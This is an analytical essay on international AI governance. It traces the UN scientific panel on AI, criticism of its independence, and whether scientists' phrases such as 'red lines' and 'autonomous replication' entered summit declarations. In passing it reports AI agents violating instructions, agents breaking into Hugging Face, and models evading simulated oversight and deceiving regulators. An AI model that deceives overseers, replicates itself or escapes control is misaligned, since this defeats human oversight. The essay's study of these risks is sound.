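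Several of the best-known calls in 2023 for an "IPCC for AI" came from politicians and business leaders. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made one in September. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made another in October. Bengio and Li had joined Guterres's Scientific Advisory Board in August, so they could advise him directly, but private conversations are rarely documented.

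### What states did with seven recommendations

The High-Level Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. Its members found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. They discussed an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules, but decided not to recommend one yet. Instead, they made seven less ambitious proposals.

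Three days later, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. The table compares the seven proposals with what states did in the Compact and afterwards.

| Advisory Body's proposal | What states did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An international scientific panel on AI | Promised it in the Compact and created it in August 2025 | Adopted, for non-military AI only |
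| A policy dialogue twice a year | Created the Global Dialogue, which meets once a year | Adopted, but less often |
| An exchange where standards bodies, companies and scientists coordinate AI standards | Called on standards bodies to work together | Weakened |
| A network of centres to train people and share computing power | Supported capacity-building in the Compact, and later began forming a network | Partly adopted |
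| A global fund for AI | Asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing | Weakened |
| A global framework for AI training data | Set up a working group on data governance in general | Weakened |
| A small AI office in the UN Secretariat | Backed an office for digital technology as a whole | Adopted in a broader form |

The panel and the dialogue cost little and committed nobody to a policy, and both survived nearly intact. The fund needed money, and in February 2026 Guterres was still asking for $3 billion to start it, according to his remarks in the Daily Tribune (2026), although he reported that states had answered his call for a capacity-building network.

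The Advisory Body published its final report three days before states adopted the Compact, which they had been negotiating for months, so the report cannot have given them the idea for the panel. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, therefore oversimplifies in calling the panel the "direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation. If the Advisory Body influenced states, it did so through its interim report or through conversations with diplomats while both groups were writing.

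### From promise to resolution

The Compact left the panel's size, membership and duties open, and states took another 11 months to settle them. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks and circulated a first draft in March 2025. The draft called for "timely and responsive outputs", including an annual report, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025).

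The Oxford researchers wanted the panel's working groups to publish every six months, with extra reports on urgent topics. The final resolution provides for an annual report and thematic briefs whenever the panel thinks them necessary. The briefs resemble the extra reports, but the first draft already called for timely work, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the researchers changed the text.

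States allowed company employees to be full members of the Panel, contrary to the advice of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a core committee with no direct ties to industry or government. Companies would have had a separate advisory council and up to three people in each working group.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution. It did not say how the panel should adopt its rules of procedure. Governments were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to staff it from several UN agencies. Yet that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies, so UN officials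 gained a role that the negotiators had tried to limit.

Guterres probably deserves more credit than any scientist for the panel's existence, because he appointed the Advisory Body and kept pressing for its proposals. No single scientist seems to have been essential, though scientists helped turn a loose comparison with the IPCC into a proposal that states could negotiate. They wrote it with lawyers, officials and executives, who together outnumbered them on the Advisory Body. The negotiators decided the panel's powers, and Maria Ressa told the General Assembly that Oweke had "negotiated this panel into existence".

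### Writing a report in six weeks

The panel first met on 3 March 2026, four months before its findings were due in Geneva. Bengio described its methods to the General Assembly in June (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members formed seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety, and ranked the ones they wanted to join. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. After three days together in Madrid in April, volunteers from every group formed a small editorial team to make urgent decisions.

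Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the report "in about a month and a half", according to the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. They held more than 60 online meetings between March and publication, and left wider consultation with outside experts for later. Three editors from the United Nations University helped draft the report.

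The panel's central finding was that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gave these reasons for concern, among others:

- Developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and governments mainly see the results that developers choose to share.
- The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15 per cent.
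- Science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and some have already violated them.
- AI systems work well in only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

The panel also described benefits, usually with conditions. For example, AI had helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but the screening prevented blindness because a care network was already in place to treat patients. The members said they could not yet draw confident conclusions about jobs and economic growth, and the resolution forbids them from assessing military AI.

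The panel's full report gives better evidence of Bengio's influence on its wording than the press release did. It uses the phrase "evidence dilemma" several times, and its governance chapter cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the phrase. It cites that report at least seven times in total, under two reference numbers. A phrase from a report that Bengio chaired had therefore entered a UN publication within 18 months, though it had not necessarily changed any government's position.

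Other members influenced the text too. The panel's explanation of why chatbots produce fluent falsehoods comes from an article that one member, Bernhard Schölkopf, had co-written the year before.

### The "floor of our concern"

Ressa told the General Assembly and reporters that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She argued that 40 people who have to agree will move towards the centre, and that the most disputed findings need the most evidence and negotiation. If she is right, the published text understates how worried many of the members are.

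This is plausible, but Ressa went further and told reporters that the report was the minimum on which all the members agreed. That contradicts the report's disclaimer that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", so some members may think particular passages are too alarming. Forty people can also reach agreement by letting each working group keep its main concerns, which would make a report longer and more worrying.

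The co-chairs used stronger language in their own names than the executive summary did. In the press release by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa said the risks "to our species" were too high. The executive summary warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

Journalists repeatedly asked the co-chairs what governments should do. One asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and harm its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said a report without prescriptions could be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

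The members did not always follow this rule. They wrote that the "most urgent governance shift required" was to regulate the systems that spread persuasive content, not just individual posts. They also suggested that Guterres's proposed fund might help poorer countries, and that a UN platform was a promising place for talks between AI developers, states and scientists. Pielke would probably call this advocacy, though the members phrased the last two points cautiously.

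### What Geneva did with the report

Guterres said that the Global Dialogue would "begin to turn science into shared action", but delegates had little time to prepare. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on Wednesday 1 July, and the Dialogue opened the following Monday, which left ministries two full working days to read the report. The report's web page has the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French.

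More than 30 panel members were due to attend the Global Dialogue. Bengio argued there that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely controlled the speed and direction of AI development, according to *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The resolution had asked the Dialogue for a summary of the discussion, not a negotiated agreement, so the report could not have produced binding commitments there.

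One of the meeting's four themes was the gap in AI capacity between richer and poorer countries. A large part of the report covered the same subject, but the resolution had listed it almost a year earlier. According to Digital Watch, China had also urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. The overlap is therefore better evidence that states influenced the scientists' choice of subjects than that the scientists influenced the states' choice.

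The panel had argued that countries need both access to AI and the power to shape how it develops. Courtney Radsch, who studies platform power and the media, thought the Dialogue lost part of this point. According to ima.press' *Geneva's AI governance week and the conflicts of interest running through it*, she objected that offering training and investment treats the divide as a shortage, when it results from a few firms owning the computers and models. But the panel had also suggested attracting private investment to build local infrastructure. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* points out that a country's own data centres may still rely on Nvidia chips and American cloud services.

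The companies were getting another forum. The UN's telecommunications agency had scheduled the first meeting of its AI for Good Global Commission in Geneva for 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed. According to Common Dreams, Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, was to chair it with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and its members included Amazon's chief executive. The agency had also helped assess candidates for the scientific panel.

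### The dispute over independence

On 8 July, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of the panel, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They stressed that they had no evidence that donors or companies had captured the panel, but argued that the public should not have to take its independence on trust. Virginia Dignum disclosed in the article that she had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel.

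The complaint about money and interests is correct. The preliminary report acknowledges the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which comes from the fortune of eBay's founder, but gives no funding amounts or conditions. Members had to disclose their interests to the UN when they applied, but the report includes no individual declarations. Each member also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise does not cover interests that could affect a member's judgment without any instructions.

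The panel also depends on governments for its meetings. In June Bengio asked the General Assembly to keep funding retreats like the one in Madrid. Spain had helped lead the negotiations that created the panel, hosted its retreat and donated money to it. Nothing in the public record suggests that Spain changed anything the panel wrote, but a larger common fund, which the Umeå researchers propose, would make people less likely to suspect such influence.

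The researchers also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings, a question that can mostly be answered from the panel's documents. The members state that they had full discretion over the contents, and they do not need government approval to publish.

#### Disagreement and priorities

Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel had played down disagreements that its mandate required it to document. The objection is fairer for some chapters than others. On the economy, the panel reports forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. It also contrasts a study that found falling employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI with Danish data showing almost no effect. On AI's long-term development, however, it lists self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration" without mentioning that some scientists doubt these will happen. Bengio's team had given such doubts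 more space in the International AI Safety Report.

Bengio told reporters that some researchers believed progress had reached a plateau. He said he saw no evidence of this but did not know which future was likely. Readers of the report would have benefited from the same explanation, including the reasons for each view.

The Umeå researchers make a weaker case that the panel put catastrophic risk ahead of present harms. Of the eight subjects in the main review of evidence, only AI agents deals mainly with systems that act by themselves, and loss of control is one of nine points under that subject. The panel gives far more space to concentrated power, inequality, disinformation and human rights. The researchers are more convincing when they say that the panel never explained how it ranked its topics.

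Events after July strengthened their complaint. The panel had named the environment and child safety as possible subjects for its thematic briefs, but its first, published on 21 September, was about loss of control. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), the brief examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Loss of control is Bengio's main concern, but the incident was also a good reason for any scientific panel to change its plans. The members said they were not predicting a severe loss of control.

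#### Whose evidence, and whose responsibility

Tucker and colleagues wrote that the panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, but relied heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them for its own claims about AI's capabilities. The report's sources partly support this criticism. The panel's account of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of software flaws, relies mainly on publications by Anthropic and Mozilla, which had used the model. But the graphs of general progress use data from Epoch AI and METR, two research nonprofits that do not sell AI models. The panel could at least mark company sources, as Bengio's team does in the International AI Safety Report.

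A week later, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared official definitions of AI and found that human designers had gradually disappeared from them. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", while the UN panel describes machines that "perceive, learn and act". The panel also wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", or excessive flattery, although companies had trained them and chosen to release them. Salvaggio feared that governments would copy this language and overlook the people they could hold responsible.

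This criticism of the definition is useful, but it applies less to the report as a whole. The panel also wrote that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable" and that private firms decide on safeguards and releases. Salvaggio attributed the definition partly to Bengio's views on existential risk, but he offered no drafting record as evidence, and 39 other people had a say in the text.

#### The funders of AI companies

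On 25 September the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation by Nafeez Ahmed. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed.

The panel's donor list is evidence of at least one such tie. Omidyar Network disclosed in April 2024 that it had invested in Anthropic, according to *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest allegations* (2026), from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a partisan American outlet. The panel's preliminary report names Omidyar's fund as a donor and describes Anthropic's work at length, but does not mention the investment, which a reader would need to know about to judge the panel's independence.

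Another tie is through Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, whose backers include Coefficient Giving. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and a grant does not give the donor a share of later profits, so this is a weaker conflict than an investment. But Bengio's role at LawZero still belongs in a public declaration of interests.

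These ties do not show that donors changed the panel's findings. The members had complained that safety depended largely on "developer goodwill", a criticism that investors in those developers would be unlikely to welcome. Four days before the investigation appeared, they had also concluded that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked in the OpenAI incident. A donor might benefit in less obvious ways, for example if warnings about powerful AI made a company's products seem more impressive. Salvaggio makes this argument about warnings of existential risk in general, but it would be very difficult to test with one report.

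Byline Times presented the UN's response as acknowledging "conflicts" of interest, but the UN could acknowledge a conflict without admitting that it affected the science. The co-chairs had set out their position before either the Umeå article or the investigation. In June Ressa told the General Assembly that members had felt the pull of governments and of "a heavily industry-funded field", but had "held the line". The panel repeated in September that UN officials did not direct its scientific work.

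Neither statement addresses the Umeå researchers' main request, for rules that outsiders could check. They wanted the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, records of its deliberations, minority views and each member's interests. They also wanted a standing committee that could exclude members from work where they had a conflict of interest, and a clearer separation between the scientists and the UN office that supports them. Most of this would not require governments to reopen the resolution, and the panel could adopt much of it before its first full annual report goes to the next Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

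## Comparing texts: did scientists' words enter the summit declarations?

When the members of the UN Scientific Panel used the phrase "evidence dilemma", they cited the report it came from. Summit declarations have no references, so if a scientist's phrase appears in one, readers can't tell from the text alone whether the drafters took it from the scientist, a company or their own officials.

One method is to list unusual phrases and specific requests that scientists published before a summit, then look for them in the declaration. Stock expressions such as "safe, secure and trustworthy" are no use, because diplomats put them in almost every text about AI. Even an unusual match does not prove influence, so the researcher still has to check whether anyone else used the phrase earlier, and then look for dated drafts or participants' accounts, as in any process tracing.

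### What the scientists published

Most of the relevant texts came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), unofficial meetings that Bengio, Yao and Russell first convened with Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. According to the series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisation that supports the meetings takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. But some signatories work for AI companies, including the head of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, who both signed in Beijing. The organisers also try to reach governments directly. In Beijing and Venice, the scientists talked on the first day and presented their statement to officials or other policymakers on the second.

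The first group met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and released its statement on the eve of the Bletchley summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, includes the full text. The signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register powerful models, require independent audits and define red lines, with immediate shutdown for any system that crossed them. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

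A week earlier, many of the same people had published a short paper. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) described the risks of large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. Yao, Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman were among the co-authors. *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit.

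Hinton joined the Dialogues for the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories drew five red lines. They wanted to rule out any AI system that could:

- make copies or better versions of itself "without explicit human approval and assistance";
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
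- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

Two more meetings followed, in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025.

### What governments signed

Governments have adopted five main texts at the four summits. Leaders and ministers issued separate ones in Seoul.

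| Text | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Scientific assessment | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Unintended issues of control" | A shared scientific understanding of risks, and a research network | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul leaders, 21 May 2024 | No such wording | No such wording | Support for AI safety institutes and cooperation between them | 10 countries and the EU, without China |
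| Seoul ministers, 22 May 2024 | "Severe risks" | Systems that "evade human oversight" | Ministers "note" Bengio's interim report and look forward to the final one | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | No such wording | No such wording | Support for the planned UN panel, but no mention of Bengio's report | More than 60 signatories, including China but not the US or Britain |
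| New Delhi, February 2026 | No such wording | No such wording | A general call to understand AI's security aspects better | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US, Britain and China |

The governments at Bletchley did not name Bengio's report in their declaration. The UK government announced it separately.

The scientists' most distinctive requests are missing from all five texts. No summit declaration asks developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, although the scientists had put that figure in both the Ditchley and Beijing statements. Governments also did not adopt the term "red lines". The Seoul ministers instead wrote about "thresholds", levels at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions. They would expect a developer to add safeguards at such a threshold, whereas a red line would prohibit the system.

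Governments also chose milder words for the danger. The scientists wrote "existential" at Ditchley and in Beijing. The Bletchley governments went as far as "catastrophic", and the Seoul ministers wrote "severe". The texts overlap mostly in describing what could go wrong.

### "Catastrophic" at Bletchley

Several of the scientists were using "catastrophic" or something stronger in the autumn of 2023, so the word looks like theirs. A draft of the declaration leaked two weeks before the summit, which makes it possible to check the order of events.

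| Date in 2023 | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | British introduction to the summit | "Loss of control" is one of two main categories of risk |
| 16 October | Leaked draft of the declaration | "Significant, even catastrophic, harm", and systems that may "reduce human control" |
| 24 October | *Managing AI Risks* | Irreversible loss of human control |
| 25 October | British discussion paper | Loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic" |
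| 31 October | Ditchley statement | "Existential risk" |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", and "unintended issues of control" |

The draft that Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported for Bloomberg in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* already contained the word "catastrophic", so the drafters did not get it from either of the texts that the scientists published later that month. The Ditchley meeting took place earlier in October, and its participants could have spoken to British officials. But the UK government had already chosen loss of control as a theme by September, in *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its Government Office for Science had also been consulting experts on the risks since April, and puts their number at more than 50.

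A better case for the scientists' influence rests on the warnings they had made that spring. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper of 25 October, said that many experts considered a catastrophic loss of control a real possibility. A footnote gives as examples the extinction statement of May 2023 and the concern of Hinton and Bengio, whom officials introduced as Turing Award winners with more citations than any other computer scientists in history. Bengio was also on the panel that reviewed the paper.

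This is direct evidence that scientific standing was useful to the British government. It is less clear whether Hinton and Bengio had persuaded the officials or the officials wanted famous names for a view they already held, as Boswell's account would predict. The officials also wrote that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, and the reviewers included Arvind Narayanan, the sceptic who later advised on Bengio's report.

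The drafters changed the passage on control more than the one on catastrophe. In the October draft, they warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". Officials used almost the same words in the British discussion paper, which suggests that the clause came from Britain. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) refers only to unintended issues of control "relating to alignment with human intent", which a minister could read as a warning about faulty software.

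So the wording became weaker during the 16 days in which Bengio, Yao and Russell published two warnings about this danger, one of them with Hinton. There is no sign that the warnings helped, though the wording might have become even weaker without them. The public record does not show who asked for the change. Britain probably did not, since its own *Chair's Summary*, which needed no one else's agreement, still referred to loss of control.

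Another possible match concerns institutions. At Ditchley, the scientists called for "a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions". The governments at Bletchley resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The Ditchley participants included a former head of Britain's Office for AI and an official from the OECD, so the idea could have reached the negotiators through them. But diplomats often use the word "network", partly because they can support one without funding it. The match would be stronger evidence of influence if the word had first appeared in a draft written after the Ditchley meeting.

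Documents that circulated with the October draft included a British plan for an annual "state of the science" report, with experts nominated by the participating countries. The plan for what became Bengio's report therefore existed at least two weeks before Britain announced his appointment, and before the Ditchley scientists released their statement. A scientist may have suggested the idea to British officials earlier, but it did not come from the statements published that October.

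### "Autonomous replication" and deception at Seoul

The closest match between a scientists' text and a summit text came ten weeks after the Beijing meeting. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers recognised that a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight could create severe risks. Their examples were circumventing safeguards, "manipulation and deception", and "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

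| | Beijing scientists, March 2024 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying | "Autonomous replication or improvement" | "Autonomous replication and adaptation" |
| Condition | "Without explicit human approval and assistance" | "Without explicit human approval or permission" |
| Deception | Misleading designers or regulators about the red lines | A way to evade human oversight |
| Force | No AI system should be able to do this | Severe risks could result |

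The timing fits, and the phrase "without explicit human approval" appears in both texts on the same subject. British officials could plausibly have carried the wording from Beijing to Seoul. *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that UK government officials were among the 24 signatories in Beijing, and Britain later co-chaired the Seoul summit. However, the Dialogues' website does not list any Beijing signatory under a British government post. Some may have changed jobs since, or preferred to be left off.

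Concordia AI also recommended the Beijing red lines at the Seoul summit and specifically mentioned deception and autonomous replication. This shows the statement was circulating there, but a speech at the summit would have come too late to shape a text that officials had already been negotiating.

The rival explanation is that the ministers' drafters took their vocabulary from people who test AI models. ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, had coined a term for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new challenges outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls this "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, and the Seoul ministers used exactly those words. ARC Evals was evaluating models for OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, so the leading companies knew the term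 as well.

British officials had adopted it by October 2023, more than four months before the Beijing meeting. In their discussion paper, they listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" among the abilities that could help a system escape control, and cited ARC Evals. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ARC Evals study, was on the discussion paper's review panel with Bengio.

The small difference between "adaptation" and "improvement" also suggests that the ministers' drafters were not copying from the Beijing statement. If they had been, they would probably have written "improvement". Adaptation, in ARC Evals' sense, means dealing with unfamiliar obstacles, whereas the Beijing scientists were worried about a system that makes itself more capable or builds a successor at least as able. In their paper, British officials had also already distinguished between a system's capabilities and its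 disposition to use them, much as the ministers distinguished between "capability" and "propensity".

The evidence on deception is more mixed. The British paper mentioned models that could maintain lies in simple games, and it treated manipulation of people as one way for AI to gain influence. The Beijing scientists feared, more specifically, that a system would fool the people responsible for checking it. The ministers' concern about AI evading oversight is closer to the scientists' fear than to the British paper. But testers had the same worry, since their results are worthless if a model can fool them.

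The condition about human approval is the best evidence that the ministers drew on the scientists' words, because it does not appear in the British paper's passage on replication. But a careful drafter could easily have added it independently, since engineers copy software all the time and ministers would not want to class an authorised backup as a severe risk. The two versions also differ slightly in substance, as the Beijing scientists required a human to approve the copying and help with it, whereas the ministers required only approval or permission.

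The phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" is weak evidence of the scientists' influence (a ratio close to 1 in the terms used earlier), because the ministers could easily have used it if the Beijing meeting had never happened. The condition about approval has a higher ratio, though probably not a very high one. Most likely, the main term came from the testers through British officials, and the Beijing statement may have supplied the condition. A British draft from February 2024 that already contained the whole sentence would rule out the Beijing statement as its source. A draft from April in which someone had added the four words would make the scientists' case much stronger, but neither draft is public.

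Bengio could also have influenced ministers without the Beijing statement. He had reviewed the British paper in which the term appeared, and governments' nominees were commenting on drafts of his interim report that same spring. Comparing published texts can miss this kind of influence, because a scientist who persuades an official in conversation leaves no phrase to trace. It can also credit scientists with words they picked up from governments. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. The Seoul ministers had used "capability" and "propensity" together 14 months earlier. This overlap does not show that Hinton and the other scientists learned about AI risk from the ministers, since both groups were using the ordinary vocabulary of model testing.

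Whatever its origin, the idea was much weaker in the Seoul text. The Beijing scientists wanted a prohibition, backed by domestic registration and by access to global markets only for countries whose rules met a common standard. The ministers described a risk and asked for more data about it. China, whose government had heard the scientists' case most directly, did not sign the ministers' text. The scientists had presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials in Beijing, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the Dialogues' website.

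### What disappeared in Paris

Looking ahead to the next summit, the Seoul ministers hoped to develop proposals on risk thresholds for consideration before it, and they looked forward to Bengio's final report. The report came out less than two weeks before leaders met in Paris, but the Paris statement mentions neither the report nor the thresholds. Summit declarations are not legally binding, and a government that ignores one faces no penalty beyond some embarrassment, which was slight in this case because a different host was writing the text.

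France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and had other priorities. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists open and trustworthy AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, the future of work and environmental sustainability among them. Safety appeared in the declaration only as one adjective in a list and in a short passage commending the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The signatories promised to keep addressing only one risk by name, the risk to the integrity of information.

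Five months before the Paris summit, the scientists issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* in Venice. It asked for emergency preparedness agreements between states and for developers to demonstrate to national authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. The Paris signatories wrote about AI in "the public interest", which sounds similar to "global public good" but mostly meant wider access to the technology. Hinton had also won his Nobel Prize that October, so the scientists' standing was higher than it had been at Bletchley.

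The host's priorities explain the wording of the declarations better than the scientists' activity does. Britain hosted one summit and co-chaired the next, and all the language about catastrophe and control appears in the texts from those two. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* observed at the time that Britain's approach had moved long-term risks to the forefront of the discussion. The language disappeared once Britain no longer led the drafting, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. This is evidence against the idea that a well-known scientist's warning has much influence without a sympathetic host.

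The Paris text was unlikely to change at the summit itself. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU governments had the version "to be adopted" by 7 February, three days before the meeting opened. The cover note mentions only a minor update to the title. Anyone who wanted to restore the Seoul language had to persuade the French drafters by then, nine days after Bengio's full report came out.

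Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* noted that the United States and Britain did not sign. Their reasons differed. The American vice-president, JD Vance, argued at the summit against heavy regulation, while Britain complained that the text was unclear on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Counting signatures would therefore group together a government that thought the summit process too cautious about AI and one that thought this text too thin.

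### What New Delhi restored

The United States and Britain, which had not signed the previous summit's declaration, endorsed the one from New Delhi in February 2026. China did too, so it had the broadest support of any summit text. The declaration called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and listed voluntary initiatives, many of them on access, skills and the use of AI for development. It did not repeat the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm or the Seoul ministers' language about systems that evade oversight.

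By the time of the summit, there was more evidence to cite than in 2023. Two weeks earlier, Bengio's team had reported experiments in which models evaded simulated oversight, much as the Seoul ministers had feared. When the ministers described that risk, they said governments needed to gather more empirical data. The summit declaration did not repeat their wording, even though such data now existed.

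The New Delhi declaration had about three times as many signatories as Bletchley's, and more signatories usually mean a vaguer text. But the need for wide agreement only partly explains the wording, since the United States and China had both accepted "catastrophic" in 2023. By 2026 the US government opposed international controls on AI, and India, the host, was more interested in spreading the technology's benefits.

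## Before and after the prizes: Turing Awards and the 2024 Nobels

The Paris declaration left out loss of control over AI only four months after Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the prize did not keep the subject on the agenda when the host had other priorities. The prize may still have made governments more eager to hear from him.

### Three winners of one award

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun share a Turing Award, but Hinton and Bengio think advanced AI might cause human extinction and LeCun does not. The award is equally good evidence for both views, so it gives a government no reason to change its estimate of that risk.

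The two-to-one split among these three gives a minister little reason to side with the majority, because three people are a tiny sample of the field and they did not form their views of the technology independently. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto in the 1980s, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs.

The shared award makes it harder to dismiss any of its winners as unqualified. A government that dislikes Bengio's warning can also quote a critic who won the same prize.

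In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible, which raised Hinton's prestige above that of the other two. The Academy was judging their work from the 1980s, not their views on whether AI could cause human extinction.

### Whom governments named

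No state mentioned Hinton, Bengio or LeCun when the Security Council discussed AI in July 2023, according to the United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). All three had held the Turing Award for years, and Hinton had left Google 11 weeks earlier amid worldwide publicity. Britain praised Alan Turing, and Ecuador mentioned Einstein, Oppenheimer and John von Neumann. Seven of the fifteen members named Zeng and Clark, who had just briefed the Council and had won neither a Turing Award nor a Nobel.

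| Meeting | Turing Award winner who spoke | States that named him | States that named the other briefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | None | None named Bengio, Hinton or LeCun | 7 of 15 (Clark and Zeng) |
| December 2024 | LeCun | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 (Li) |
| 24 September 2025 | Bengio | 6 of 26 | 5 of 26 (Choi) |

The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council on Artificial intelligence* and cover the first day of the debate. One state also named Hinton that day, and none named LeCun.

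States named the Turing Award winner about as often as the colleague who spoke beside him, which suggests they were mostly being polite to their guests. In December 2024, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked LeCun and Li in the same sentence and called them both professors (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). In September 2025, Lee Jae Myung introduced Bengio as a professor at the Université de Montréal, and no state mentioned his Turing Award.

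Bengio had one more mention than Choi because David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, named him as chair of the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat Britain provides. Bengio also relied on that post in his own speech, telling the Council that the report had the backing of 30 countries and involved more than 100 experts. He did not mention his prize.

An official's thanking a scientist by name is weak evidence that the official accepts the scientist's views. Michael Kratsios thanked Bengio by name on behalf of the United States, then described "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. The president of Slovenia, Nataša Pirc Musar, paid Bengio more attention, adding a remark at the end of her speech about his points on transparency and trust between countries. Bengio had called transparency the most important protection for the public, and had said that states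 that distrust each other need technical ways to verify an agreement. Her remark sounds improvised, so it is better evidence that she was listening than a prepared thank-you would be. But she had told the Council that she used to be a data protection lawyer, so she probably needed little persuading about transparency.

### The tiger cub

Lee was the only speaker to name Hinton. Hinton had told CBS News in April 2025 that humanity was like the owner of a cute tiger cub, who ought to worry unless they can be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. Lee told the Council that Bengio and Choi had reminded him of this comparison. He added that the cub could instead become "a beloved companion like Derpy", the tiger in the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*.

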